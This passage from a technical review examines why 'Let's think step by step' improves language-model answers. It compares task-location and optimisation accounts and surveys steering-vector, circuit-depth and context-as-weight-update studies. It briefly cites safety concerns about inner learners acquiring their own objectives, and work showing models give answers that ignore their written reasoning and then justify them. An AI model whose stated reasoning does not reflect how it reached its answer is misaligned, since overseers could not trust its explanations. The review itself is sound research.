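If models learn from the pairs in a prompt, wrong outputs should mislead them. In the regression example, swapping the two outputs gives the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2), which lowers the least-squares prediction at x = 3 from 6 to 4.8. Wrong outputs should matter less if the examples only indicate the task, because the inputs and format still show what kind of task it is.

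Min and colleagues published the best-known result of this kind in 2022. Lampinen and colleagues report that models in that study could still perform a task accurately when the examples contained random answers, and they take this as a sign that models often recall a task from training without learning anything new. Evidence from inside models also supports this view. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Todd and colleagues, who found that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which triggers the model to perform it.

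Other experiments show that models can learn new pairings. Hahn and Goyal cite studies in which sufficiently large models learned deliberately wrong categories, such as "animal" for volleyball and "sport" for onions and broccoli. A model that only recognised a familiar task would give the usual categories. According to Anwar and colleagues, larger models have stronger priors, but the prompt also overrides those priors more readily, and instruction tuning makes this overriding less likely.

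In 2023 Pan and colleagues distinguished two abilities, task recognition and task learning. Shen and colleagues used the distinction to explain why LLaMa did well with few examples when fine-tuning did not. They suggested that the model may recognise the task from the examples and then rely on what it learned in pretraining. Few-shot prompts can involve either ability, and the optimisation account is more plausible for task learning. The step-by-step phrase gives the model no new pairing of inputs with outputs to learn, so its effect looks much more like task recognition.

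### Predictions for different phrases

The two accounts make different predictions about the effect of adding a phrase to a prompt that contains no examples. The predictions for the optimisation account assume that only input-output pairs can provide an error signal.

| Kind of phrase | Task-location account | Optimisation account |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, such as "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy rises if the phrase often introduces worked solutions and the model can write good ones | No change |
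| Irrelevant, such as "Abrakadabra!" | Little change, unless the phrase usually appears in text with worse answers | No change |
| Misleading, such as "Don't think. Just feel." | Accuracy falls, or the model continues to answer without working | No change |

In Kojima and colleagues' tests, only the helpful phrases made answers much more accurate, which fits the task-location account. The optimisation account fits most of the other results but fails to predict this improvement. The misleading phrases are a poor test, though, because the model was already answering directly and getting most problems wrong, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

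This evidence is also a weak test of the task-location account, which predicts only the direction of the effect. To predict that "First," would work much better than "Let's think", researchers would need to know how often each phrase introduces a good solution in the training data. Without that information, they can explain almost any ranking afterwards by supposing that the phrase that worked better usually comes before better text.

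### Limiting the theory to demonstrations

One reply to the no-data version of the argument is that the theory uses the narrow sense of in-context learning, so it does not cover the effect of "think step by step". *Learning without training* notes that work connecting gradient descent with in-context learning in standard transformers has largely used prompts made of input-output pairs.

The reply protects the theory from refutation, but it makes the results for few-shot prompts harder to interpret. In Kojima and colleagues' main comparison, the phrase produced about four-fifths of the improvement that eight worked examples did. If the phrase can do that without any learning from data, much of the improvement from worked examples may not involve such learning either. A defender could propose two separate mechanisms that happen to have similar effects, but would then need evidence for the second.

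A bolder reply is that the prompt does contain examples. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that any two tokens might serve as an input and an output, so "think step by step" would itself supply pairs, such as "step" followed by "by". Correcting errors on these pairs would not teach the model arithmetic, but it might make similar text more likely, including worked solutions. The regression results do not cover this process. Later work more generally treats any prompt as a change to the model's weights.

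### The prompt as a starting point

Gradient descent has to start somewhere, and with a good starting point it needs few examples. In the regression example, the weight started at 0. If it starts at 1.5 instead, the initial prediction at x = 3 is 4.5. The two examples then show errors of 0.5 and 1, and one step gives

4.5 + 0.05 × (0.5 × 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 × 3) = 4.875

Starting from 0, the same step gives only 1.5. With no examples, the prediction is 4.5, already fairly close to the correct answer of 6. The phrase might work by giving the model a better starting point.

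Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied starting points in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*. Earlier regression experiments had drawn the hidden weights from a distribution with an average of zero, which made zero the natural place to start. When they used a nonzero average, a layer of linear attention that started from zero could no longer match one step of gradient descent. With ten numbers per input, adding attention heads narrowed the gap until there were 11. The remaining gap grew with the squared length of the average weight vector, and it closed when they let the layer learn an initial guess for each query.

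Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) had already found in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* that linear attention alone falls short on such problems. Adding a simple multilayer perceptron brought the network close to the best possible accuracy and let it learn a starting point.

The reply works only if the prompt sets the starting point, but in both studies training sets it and stores it in the network's weights. Xie, Yuan and colleagues also had two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, rate how similar two sentences were. Every prompt contained ten rated pairs. Both models made smaller errors when the prompt also included a smaller model's guess for each of those pairs and for the pair to be rated.

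That result is weak evidence about the step-by-step phrase. Each guess was a number for a specific pair of sentences, so it gave the model relevant information that the phrase does not. The rated pairs also showed how reliable the guesses were. A model could improve by staying close to the guess, without optimising from it.

A deeper problem with the reply is that a prompt without examples gives gradient descent no steps to take, so the final prediction is the starting point, and the whole improvement comes from whatever chose it. (The zero-shot term in Dai and colleagues' theory has the same role as the starting point.) The phrase is also the same for every task, but a good starting point for y = 2x is a poor one for y = 5x. The model would therefore have to find a suitable start by combining the phrase with the question and its knowledge from pretraining, which is the task-location account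 in different terms.

The reply does make the testable prediction that the phrase should matter less when the prompt also contains examples. In the regression example, the predictions from the two starting points differ by 4.5 at first and by 3.375 after one step, and the difference disappears as both approach 6. Kojima and colleagues did find that the phrase added little to eight worked examples. But the task-location account predicts this too, because worked examples already indicate that a solution should follow.

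### Choosing among learning algorithms

The phrase might also select which of several learning algorithms a model runs. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2023 proof by Bai and colleagues that a single transformer can choose between learning algorithms based on the prompt, for instance using one when the outputs are numbers and another when they are classes. Bai and colleagues also proved that a transformer can imitate the training of a small neural network by gradient descent, using two of its layers for each step, so the available algorithms need not be limited to linear problems.

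The proof shows that a fixed network can behave differently when the prompt indicates a different kind of problem, which is roughly what an instruction does. However, the algorithms in the proof learn from examples, so selecting a better one doesn't help if the prompt contains no examples.

To explain "think step by step", the selection reply would have to let the model choose procedures that don't learn from the prompt, such as working through an arithmetic problem. The task-location account describes that kind of choice. The selection reply is more useful for prompts that combine an instruction with examples, where the instruction could affect how the model learns from the examples.

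### Two descriptions of one process

*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* concludes that Bayesian inference and gradient descent are compatible explanations of in-context learning, partly because earlier work had interpreted gradient descent as a form of Bayesian inference.

Both descriptions can be correct, because the Bayesian one specifies the answer and gradient descent is a procedure for reaching it. Ridge regression shows this. For the two pairs in the running example, with λ = 1, it predicts 5. This answer minimises a loss and, with suitable assumptions about the noise and the likely weights, is also the best Bayesian estimate. It can be computed by gradient descent or by solving the formula directly.

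With no examples, the ridge regression weight is 0/(0 + 1) = 0, which is both the Bayesian starting assumption and the starting point of gradient descent. Neither description gives the phrase "think step by step" any role. The Bayesian description can add one by treating the phrase as evidence about what kind of text will follow. To match it, the optimisation account would need a loss that depends on the phrase and whose gradient leads towards worked solutions. Calling any Bayesian update "optimisation" would remove the need for such a loss, but then almost any useful effect of a prompt would count as optimisation, and the theory would no longer make a specific claim about how transformers work.

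The review's author sees a real disagreement over whether models learn from a prompt or only locate what they learned in pretraining. The author argues that only locating prior learning is less worrying for AI safety, because it involves no inner learning process that might acquire its own objective.

### What "alone" concedes

Even if optimisation alone cannot explain in-context learning, gradient descent could still be the main mechanism when a prompt pairs inputs with unfamiliar outputs. Several mechanisms might also operate on a single prompt, with an instruction selecting the task and the examples refining the answers.

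The argument rules out a claim that may have no defenders. Shen and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task, but they admitted that it might be too strong. Even that hypothesis was about prompts with demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The argument is more of a problem for anyone who uses the regression results to explain why prompts work in general.

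The word "alone" also leaves open whether optimisation contributes to the effect of the phrase. The no-data version of the argument is strongest for the first token after the phrase, when the model has only the question and the phrase. It weakens with each step the model writes, because the steps contain intermediate results that later passes can use. To show that optimisation plays no part, researchers would need to know what those later passes do with the written steps.

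## What the phrase does and what the written steps do: 2023 to 2026

"Let's think step by step" raises accuracy only if the phrase makes the model write steps more often and those steps improve its answers. The no-data version of the argument is mainly about whether the phrase leads to more steps, and the one-pass version is mainly about whether the steps improve the answers.

### Splitting the gain in two

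Suppose a model writes steps with probability p. It is right a share a_s of the time when it writes them and a share a_d when it answers directly, so

accuracy = p × a_s + (1 − p) × a_d

If the phrase changes p and nothing else, then

gain = (p_after − p_before) × (a_s − a_d)

For example, suppose the phrase raises p from 0.1 to 0.95, and the model is right 80% of the time with steps and 20% without them. Accuracy rises from 26% to 77%, a gain of 0.85 × 0.6, or 51 points.

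Because the gain is a product, it is zero if either factor is zero. Kojima and colleagues' small models often wrote something that looked like steps, but the steps didn't help, so a_s was no higher than a_d. On CommonsenseQA, writing steps caused the model to miss questions it would otherwise have got right, which made the second factor negative. And if a model already writes steps without being asked, the phrase can't raise p much.

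A real phrase may change more than p. If it also makes the steps more careful, raising a_s from 0.8 to 0.85, accuracy rises by another 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 5 points. Without the phrase, a_s is also hard to measure. If a model writes steps for only 10% of questions, those questions are probably not a random sample, so its accuracy on them may not predict how well it would do with steps on the rest. Still, the formula separates how often the model writes steps from how much they help, while a single accuracy score combines the two.

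### Reasoning found by changing one token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, got models to write steps without adding anything to the question. Models using greedy decoding usually answer a bare question directly. They instead started an answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily.

In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. PaLM 2-L's greedy answer was $60. When the model started instead from its tenth most likely first token, it wrote "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses" and went on to work out the correct total, $64.

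Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence to choose among the ten answers without knowing which was right. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. The worked solution to Kylar's problem scored 0.994, and none of the direct answers they list scored above 0.06. For 88% of the first 100 GSM8K problems, the answer with the highest confidence came with a chain of thought.

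They compared this method with the step-by-step phrase on GSM8K, using two models without instruction tuning:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Ten random samples, most common answer | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Phrase, greedy decoding | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Phrase, ten random samples, most common answer | 39.4% | 85.3% |

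Both models could therefore write useful solutions after pretraining alone, but they rarely started one. In the formula, p was low while a_s was already well above a_d. This is evidence against any explanation in which the model learns to reason from the phrase, because the prompt contained only the question and the labels "Q:" and "A:".

When each method produced ten answers, however, using the phrase scored 14 points higher than changing the first token on Mistral-7B and 22 points higher on PaLM 2-L. For some problems, perhaps none of the ten first tokens led to a good solution, or the confidence measure picked the wrong answer. The phrase may also have improved the steps themselves. We can't tell from the scores which of these mattered most.

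Wang and Zhou's method also worked less well on artificial problems that need many steps. In one task, the model had to work out which side of a coin was up after people might have turned it over. The method raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model could describe the flips one by one but made mistakes about which side was up. Wang and Zhou thought worked examples have more of a "teaching" role on such problems, for instance by showing the model that it should write down the current state after every step. If so, the task-location account fits familiar problems best, and learning from demonstrations matters more when the model has not learned a suitable procedure in pretraining.

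### A vector in place of the phrase

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. If the phrase mainly switches the model into a different way of answering, adding a suitable vector to the residual stream might have the same effect.

Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried this with small instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. They gave each model about 300 questions twice, once with a request to think step by step and once with a request to answer immediately. For each request, they averaged the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens and questions, then subtracted the "immediate" average from the "step by step" one. They added the resulting steering vector to the model's activations on new questions without the request to think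 step by step.

On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 73.9% with the request to think step by step and 79.2% with the vector added once, while it processed the prompt. On average over four benchmarks, both models scored between one and two points higher with the vector than with the request.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply examples or information about any particular question. This fits the view that the phrase triggers something already present in the model.

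However, Zhang and Viteri report no scores for the models with neither the request nor the vector, which is a serious gap because instruction-tuned models often write steps anyway. In one of their examples, they ask Mistral how many people four schools send to a basketball tournament. Without the vector, Mistral wrote out its working but did not add the boys' and girls' teams together, and answered 24. With the vector, it correctly answered 48. The vector improved the steps here but did not cause the model to write them. Zhang and Viteri also recorded activity while the models were writing their answers, so the vector partly reflects the models' activity midway through a solution, not only the effect of reading the request.

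*Learning to Ponder* (2025) uses Kojima and colleagues' wording more directly. It takes a model's internal activity after "Let's think step by step about this problem" and subtracts its activity after a prompt for a direct answer. The resulting vector steers the model towards deliberate reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) finds vectors for narrower habits, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, in two models trained to reason at length. On 50 new problems, adding the vector for a habit made the models show it more often, and subtracting the vector made them show it less. Reasoning habits therefore seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, and a prompt could plausibly shift the activity along those directions too.

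### Instructions and demonstrations inside the model

Instructions and demonstrations might produce the same internal signal if both work by indicating a task. If models instead learn from demonstrations by a special process, we would expect at least some of the internal mechanisms to differ. Two studies looked for overlap between these mechanisms and came to different conclusions.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, worked with function vectors, a method from Todd and colleagues' research on how attention heads represent tasks. (An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.) The method has three steps:

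- Run the model on prompts with correct demonstrations and record each head's average output at the last token.
- Run it on demonstrations with shuffled answers, replacing one head's output at a time with the recorded average, and note how much more probable the right answer becomes.
- Add up the recorded outputs of the 20 heads that help most. The sum is the function vector.

Davidson and colleagues adapted this to short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", with unrelated text in place of the shuffled demonstrations. When they added the instruction vectors to prompts that didn't state the task, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. However, the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had only seven in common in Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in models with 8 billion.

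Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the two vectors carry different information.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a different kind of head and found much more overlap. They translated each head's output into the words it made most probable. Some heads produced words that describe the task, such as "opposite" when the model had to give antonyms, or "cities" when it had to name a capital. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were active for both instructions and demonstrations.

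The shared heads also affected the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues recorded the heads' output after an instruction and after demonstrations, then inserted each recording into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". The two recordings improved accuracy by similar amounts, though the improvement varied greatly between tasks. More demonstrations generally made the heads more active, and prompts that failed tended to activate them weakly.

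The two results are compatible because the studies selected heads by different criteria. Yang, Li and colleagues counted a head if at least one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer. A model could have a shared signal that names the task and separate heads that respond to the form of the prompt. The shared signal favours the task-location account, but the separate heads allow for a process that only demonstrations trigger.

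*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) adds that models represent which task they are doing through most of a prompt, but the representations that can make a model perform the task in a new context appear only now and then, at key tokens. This pattern would be unexpected in an implicit learner whose usable solution improves steadily with each example, though such a learner could also store its solution in a form that this method doesn't detect.

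None of these studies is a direct test of "Let's think step by step", because their instructions all name a task.

### More room for serial computation

The other factor in the formula, a_s − a_d, depends on how the steps affect the answer. One explanation starts with the fixed number of layers in a single forward pass, which limits how many stages a calculation can have when each stage needs the previous result.

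Suppose five cards are in the order A B C D E and a model has to follow a list of swaps. Swapping the first two cards gives B A C D E, then swapping the second and third gives B C A D E, and swapping the first and third gives A C B D E. If the model writes down each new order, it needs only the latest order and the next swap to produce the next one, so each forward pass does one easy update, however long the list is.

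A model that has to answer immediately can save some time by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. That takes about three rounds for eight swaps and ten for a thousand. Longer lists need more rounds, but the model's number of layers is fixed. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, for any Boolean circuit with T gates, there is a transformer with a fixed number of layers that gets the same result by writing about T tokens. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that compute AND, OR or NOT from earlier values. Each token is the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention fetches the next gate's inputs and a multilayer perceptron combines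 them. Each written token becomes an input, so the transformer can use all its layers again for the next gate.

They also trained small transformers on four problems, including finding the combined effect of a list of reorderings of five items. Without steps, accuracy on this task mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing, but with steps even shallow networks learned it. A third group of networks learned to predict the same intermediate results during training but could not read them back as input. They did much worse on reorderings than the networks that used steps, so the benefit did not come only from the extra information in the training data. The third group did well at adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, a task with a parallel shortcut, as long as the lists were not too long.

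How much a model gains also depends on how many steps it writes, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer gains little at most. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, which reads one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed set of states it is in. In the card example, the states are the 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time.

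Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, describes the same broad pattern. Essentially all known results limit transformers without a chain of thought to one class of problems, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

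These theorems all show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. They also concern problems that can grow without limit, while the problems in Kojima and colleagues' tests were short. The juggler problem takes two halvings, and the largest GPT-3 had 96 layers, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the whole reason the model answered 8.

The theorems neither support nor undermine the optimisation account. Gradient descent is a serial computation, so written steps would let a model carry out more of it, but they would help with long division in the same way. A proof that transformers can run any algorithm of a certain length doesn't show which algorithm a trained model runs.

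The theory helps to explain why Wei and colleagues found no benefit when a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning. As Li and colleagues point out, the next forward pass gains depth only if the written token carries a result, and a dot doesn't. Meaningless tokens do give a network extra positions at which to compute in parallel, so a model trained to use them could still benefit on problems that it can split into independent parts. A general phrase in the prompt would not provide that training.

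### Facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proposed an explanation that applies even to short problems. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Text about France usually says that the capital is Paris, and text about Paris describes its climate, but few texts connect France directly with its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it learned well instead of one it rarely saw.

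In terms of probability, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C, and that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = the sum over all values of B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% when B is false. The probability that C is true when A is true is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that never saw A and C together might instead use how often C is true in general, which is 45% if B is true half the time. The model can get close to 73% by first generating a value for B, estimating C from that value, and averaging over several attempts.

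Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate when the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. They then trained ten-layer transformers on artificial data about 100 true-or-false variables. Each training sample covered only a small group of related variables, and some strongly connected pairs never appeared together.

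On those missing pairs, the models made much better estimates when they generated intermediate variables first. They did almost as well with variables they chose themselves as with ideal ones chosen by the researchers. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so here too the benefit came from the content of the steps, not the extra tokens.

How much the steps helped depended heavily on the training data. They brought no substantial benefit when each sample covered nearly all the variables. They also helped little when the samples grouped largely unrelated variables, because the models then had no reliable links to combine. Direct predictions were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that appeared together in the small groups.

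This is good evidence that steps can help without optimisation on the prompt. The prompt gave the model one known value and the name of the variable to predict, so there were no example pairs to fit. The model applied relationships stored in its weights, one at a time. Prystawski and colleagues considered their findings most relevant to prompts without examples.

The experiment still differs greatly from a language model solving word problems. Its variables were either true or false, and its estimates averaged ten separate chains of steps. The errors were larger with fewer chains, and Kojima and colleagues used only one per question. It would also be hard to find out which facts appeared together in the training data of GPT-3 or PaLM.

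### Steps as a series of familiar tasks

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, combine a similar idea with the Bayesian version of the task-location account. They treat the hidden concept behind a document as a task, and assume that a worked solution consists of several tasks in sequence. For example, if Bob has four boxes of five chocolates and gives away two chocolates, finding how many remain takes a multiplication, 4 × 5 = 20, and then a subtraction, 20 − 2 = 18. The model may have mastered both tasks in pretraining without having seen them in this order. Worked examples then help by showing which familiar task comes next.

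Their theorem sets an upper limit on the model's error. With m plain examples, one factor in this limit shrinks like r to the power m, where r is a number below 1 that reflects how ambiguous the examples are. With m worked examples, which include reasoning, the factor shrinks like r to the power m × K, where K measures how many steps distinguish the right series of tasks from a wrong one. If r is 0.5, two plain examples reduce the factor to 0.25, while two worked examples with K = 3 reduce it to 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. These numbers only illustrate the trend, because the limit has other factors, one of which grows with each worked example.

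With no examples, m is 0 and the factor stays at 1, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement from the phrase alone. The phrase might help by making a series of small tasks more likely, but Jiao and colleagues do not prove this. Their proof also uses a one-layer network whose width grows exponentially with the length of the text. The proof describes what a model with nearly correct probabilities would write, but does not show how a real transformer computes those probabilities.

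Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much models take from worked examples and how much from pretraining. They gave models with 8 to 27 billion parameters worked examples on other topics, such as sports or coin flips, followed by GSM8K problems. The models copied some of the examples' wording but still did arithmetic suited to the problem, and some of these prompts worked much better than the phrase alone. This suggests that the models already had most of what they needed. The result is more favourable to mismatched examples than Kojima and colleagues' test with commonsense questions.

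They also gave models examples with mistakes in them. Four or five examples with wrong answers or wrong steps made little difference, but 40 roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates. On the coin-flip task, where the wrong examples always gave the opposite answer, even an 8-billion-parameter model began to reverse its answers. A few examples seem to work mainly as cues, but many can override what the model learned in pretraining. This finding fits the optimisation account better than any other finding on chains of thought from this period. A learner that fits its data will also fit wrong data, though this is true of other learning procedures too.

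### Shortened and altered reasoning

If steps help because of what they contain, removing or changing them should affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer from what remained. They checked how often that answer matched the one given after the full reasoning. Accuracy was higher with a chain of thought on seven of their eight tasks, but a correct answer after some reasoning doesn't mean that the reasoning produced it, because the model may have settled on the answer beforehand.

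*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same test and a second one that inserted errors into the reasoning. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model often reached its final answer early, so the later steps made little difference. When the model broke the question into smaller ones, it needed more of the reasoning to reach the same answer, and the inserted errors changed its answer more often.

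These averages cover every question, including those the model would have got right without any steps. Those questions add nothing to a_s − a_d. The gain comes from questions where the steps turn a wrong answer into a right one, such as the GSM8K problems that PaLM solved only with the phrase. The steps could be essential for this smaller group even if the model settles most answers early.

Later work confirms that models can ignore their written reasoning. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (October 2026) notes that each token of the answer depends on the question as well as the reasoning, so a model can always bypass the reasoning. In some studies it cites, the order of the options influenced a model's multiple-choice answer, which the model then justified. In others, a model made an error in its steps but corrected it in the answer without mentioning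 it.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that affects whether it uses a particular step. Adding the corresponding vector at the step's tokens could make the model rely on the step, and subtracting it could make the model disregard the step, in some cases changing a wrong answer to the correct one. So writing a step and using it are partly separate processes, and a_s depends on both.

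Cases where a model ignores an altered step count against an optimisation account in which the model treats its own steps as data, because a learner should respond to a change in its data. Cases where the answer changes with the steps neither support that account nor count against it. For example, if a model writes "75 punches a round" and later multiplies 75 by 5, changing the 75 will change the total whether the model is learning from that number or just reading it.

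## Treating any prompt as a change of weights: 2025 to 2026

*Learning without training*, published by Dherin, Munn and colleagues in July 2025, is the best reply to the no-data version of the argument, which assumes that a prompt without examples gives an optimiser nothing to use. They proved that any piece of text in a prompt has the same effect on the next token as a particular change to the model's weights. The text doesn't have to contain questions and answers, so the theorem covers "Let's think step by step" as well as a list of solved problems. Dai and colleagues had described demonstrations in a similar way, but only after leaving out the softmax. Dherin and colleagues leave attention as it is and put the change into the weights that come after it.

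### Moving a phrase into the weights

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, which first multiplies its input by a weight matrix, W. Suppose a model has written the first word of its answer and is processing that word to predict the second. If the prompt lacks the step-by-step phrase, the attention output for this word is a vector a, and adding the phrase changes it to a + d.

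With the phrase, the perceptron starts by computing W(a + d). To get the same result without the phrase, W has to change by some amount ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d)

Since Wa appears on both sides, this comes down to ΔW a = W d. Many matrices satisfy that equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest, meaning the one whose squared entries have the lowest total:

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying a by this matrix gives W d, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the division. The formula works for any nonzero a.

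For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 0.5). Then every entry of ΔW is 0 except the lower left, which is 0.5. W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), the same result W would give with the phrase in the prompt. Putting a 7 in the lower right of ΔW would not change this result, because the 7 would multiply the zero in a, but ΔW would no longer be the smallest matrix that produces it.

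Mathematicians call such a change rank-1, because every row of the matrix is a multiple of a single row, in this case (1, 0). It affects only inputs with some component along a. The vector (0, 1), for instance, gives the same output as before.

A standard transformer also adds the attention output directly to the perceptron's output, so the 0.5 would still be missing there. A second change restores it by adding d to the perceptron's final bias, a fixed vector included in every output. The first layer then produces exactly what it would have produced with the phrase, so the second layer receives the right input, and the same calculation works for it and every later layer.

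### A different update for every token

The formula contains a, which depends on the token the model is processing. If the next token has a = (0, 1) and the phrase again makes a difference of (0, 0.5), that token needs a matrix with 0.5 in the lower right. The first token's matrix would leave it at (0, 1) instead of raising it to (0, 1.5). In a real model, d also varies, since each token gives the phrase a different amount of attention.

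"Let's think step by step" therefore has a separate update for every layer and every token that comes after it, so a 100-token answer from a 26-layer model would need 2,600 updates. Dherin and colleagues point out that this is a basic difference from fine-tuning, which changes the weights once and then uses them for every input.

### From one layer to Gemma 3 and Falcon

Innocenti (2025), in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, noted that the original theorem did not consider several layers at once or the generation of more than one token. Step-by-step answers need both. A few months later, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every layer, every position in the text, and the form of layer normalisation that most language models use. They checked it on five-layer transformers they had trained on small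 regression problems, and the predictions matched. Dherin and colleagues ran a similar check on a ten-layer transformer. After they removed the context and changed the weights, the outputs of its layers differed from the originals by only about a millionth.

Recent language models also differ from the transformer in the original proof. Gemma and Llama have no bias to hold the second change, and their perceptrons begin with two matrices instead of one. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues found suitable changes for these designs and several others in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026). For Gemma, they make a rank-1 change to each of the two matrices and put the remaining difference into a vector that scales the perceptron's output.

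The researchers tested this on the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model wrote its forecast in the usual way. For comparison, at each token the researchers removed the prompt and everything the model had written so far, kept only the current token, and calculated new weights to make up for the missing text. If the two models predicted different tokens, the changed model had to continue from the original's choice, so the experiment tested next-token predictions and not free writing.

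With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. Agreement fell to 87.5% in a less precise 16-bit format, because the calculation for Gemma divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the update restored it to 100%. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with images in the prompt. For Falcon-7B, which has a simpler design, agreement was 100% in both formats.

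These tests confirm that the algebra holds in real language models, even when a prompt doesn't work. Another prompt called for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter "e". The original Gemma didn't follow the constraint, and the changed model reproduced its output just as closely. The conditions in Goldwaser and colleagues' theorems concern the model's architecture and rule out certain zero values, but they don't require the prompt to improve anything.

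The update isn't unique either, because infinitely many changes would give the same output. Goldwaser and colleagues chose small changes spread over all the layers, partly because these are easier to interpret. In theory, changing only the last layer could reproduce the whole effect of the prompt, but this caused numerical problems in practice. The calculation therefore doesn't show where in the model any learning took place.

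To find the new weights, the researchers first run the original model on the full prompt and record each layer's output. They then solve for weights that reproduce those outputs. By then the model has already computed its answer in an ordinary forward pass, so the change of weights isn't how it arrives at that answer either.

### One fixed patch for an instruction

If the updates for different tokens were similar enough, a single fixed change might replace them all. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for such a change, which they call a thought patch. They choose the matrix M that comes closest to all the separate updates in the least-squares sense:

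M = the matrix with the lowest total of |M a − W d|² over a set of example tokens

For the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the same d as before, a matrix with a lower row of (0.5, 0.5) is exactly right. For a third token, (1, 1), with the same d, this matrix would add 1 to the second entry instead of 0.5. The least-squares compromise for all three tokens has a lower row of (⅓, ⅓). It is slightly wrong for each of them, adding about 0.33 for the first two and 0.67 for the third.

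Mazzawi and colleagues made patches of this kind for the billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using five or ten examples per instruction. They then compared the original model with the instruction in its prompt to the patched model without the instruction.

| Instruction | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply three numbers | 100% | 100% |
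| Translate a French word into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Convert between countries and capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, not the share of exact answers. The arithmetic results are less reliable than they look, because each comes from only 20 test problems with single-digit numbers and is the best score from ten rounds of patching.

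A patch could also replace a longer instruction to rewrite toxic sentences politely. 6.2% of the rewritten sentences were toxic with the patch and 6.7% with the instruction, compared with 90.5% of the original sentences. The patched model preserved the sentences' meaning somewhat less well.

The method had more trouble with new facts. When the prompt defined an invented dictionary of 32 entries, the patched model retrieved 91% of them if the questions were worded like those used to make the patch, but only 43% if they were worded differently. The patch had partly fitted the form of the questions. When the dictionary had only one entry, the wording made no difference.

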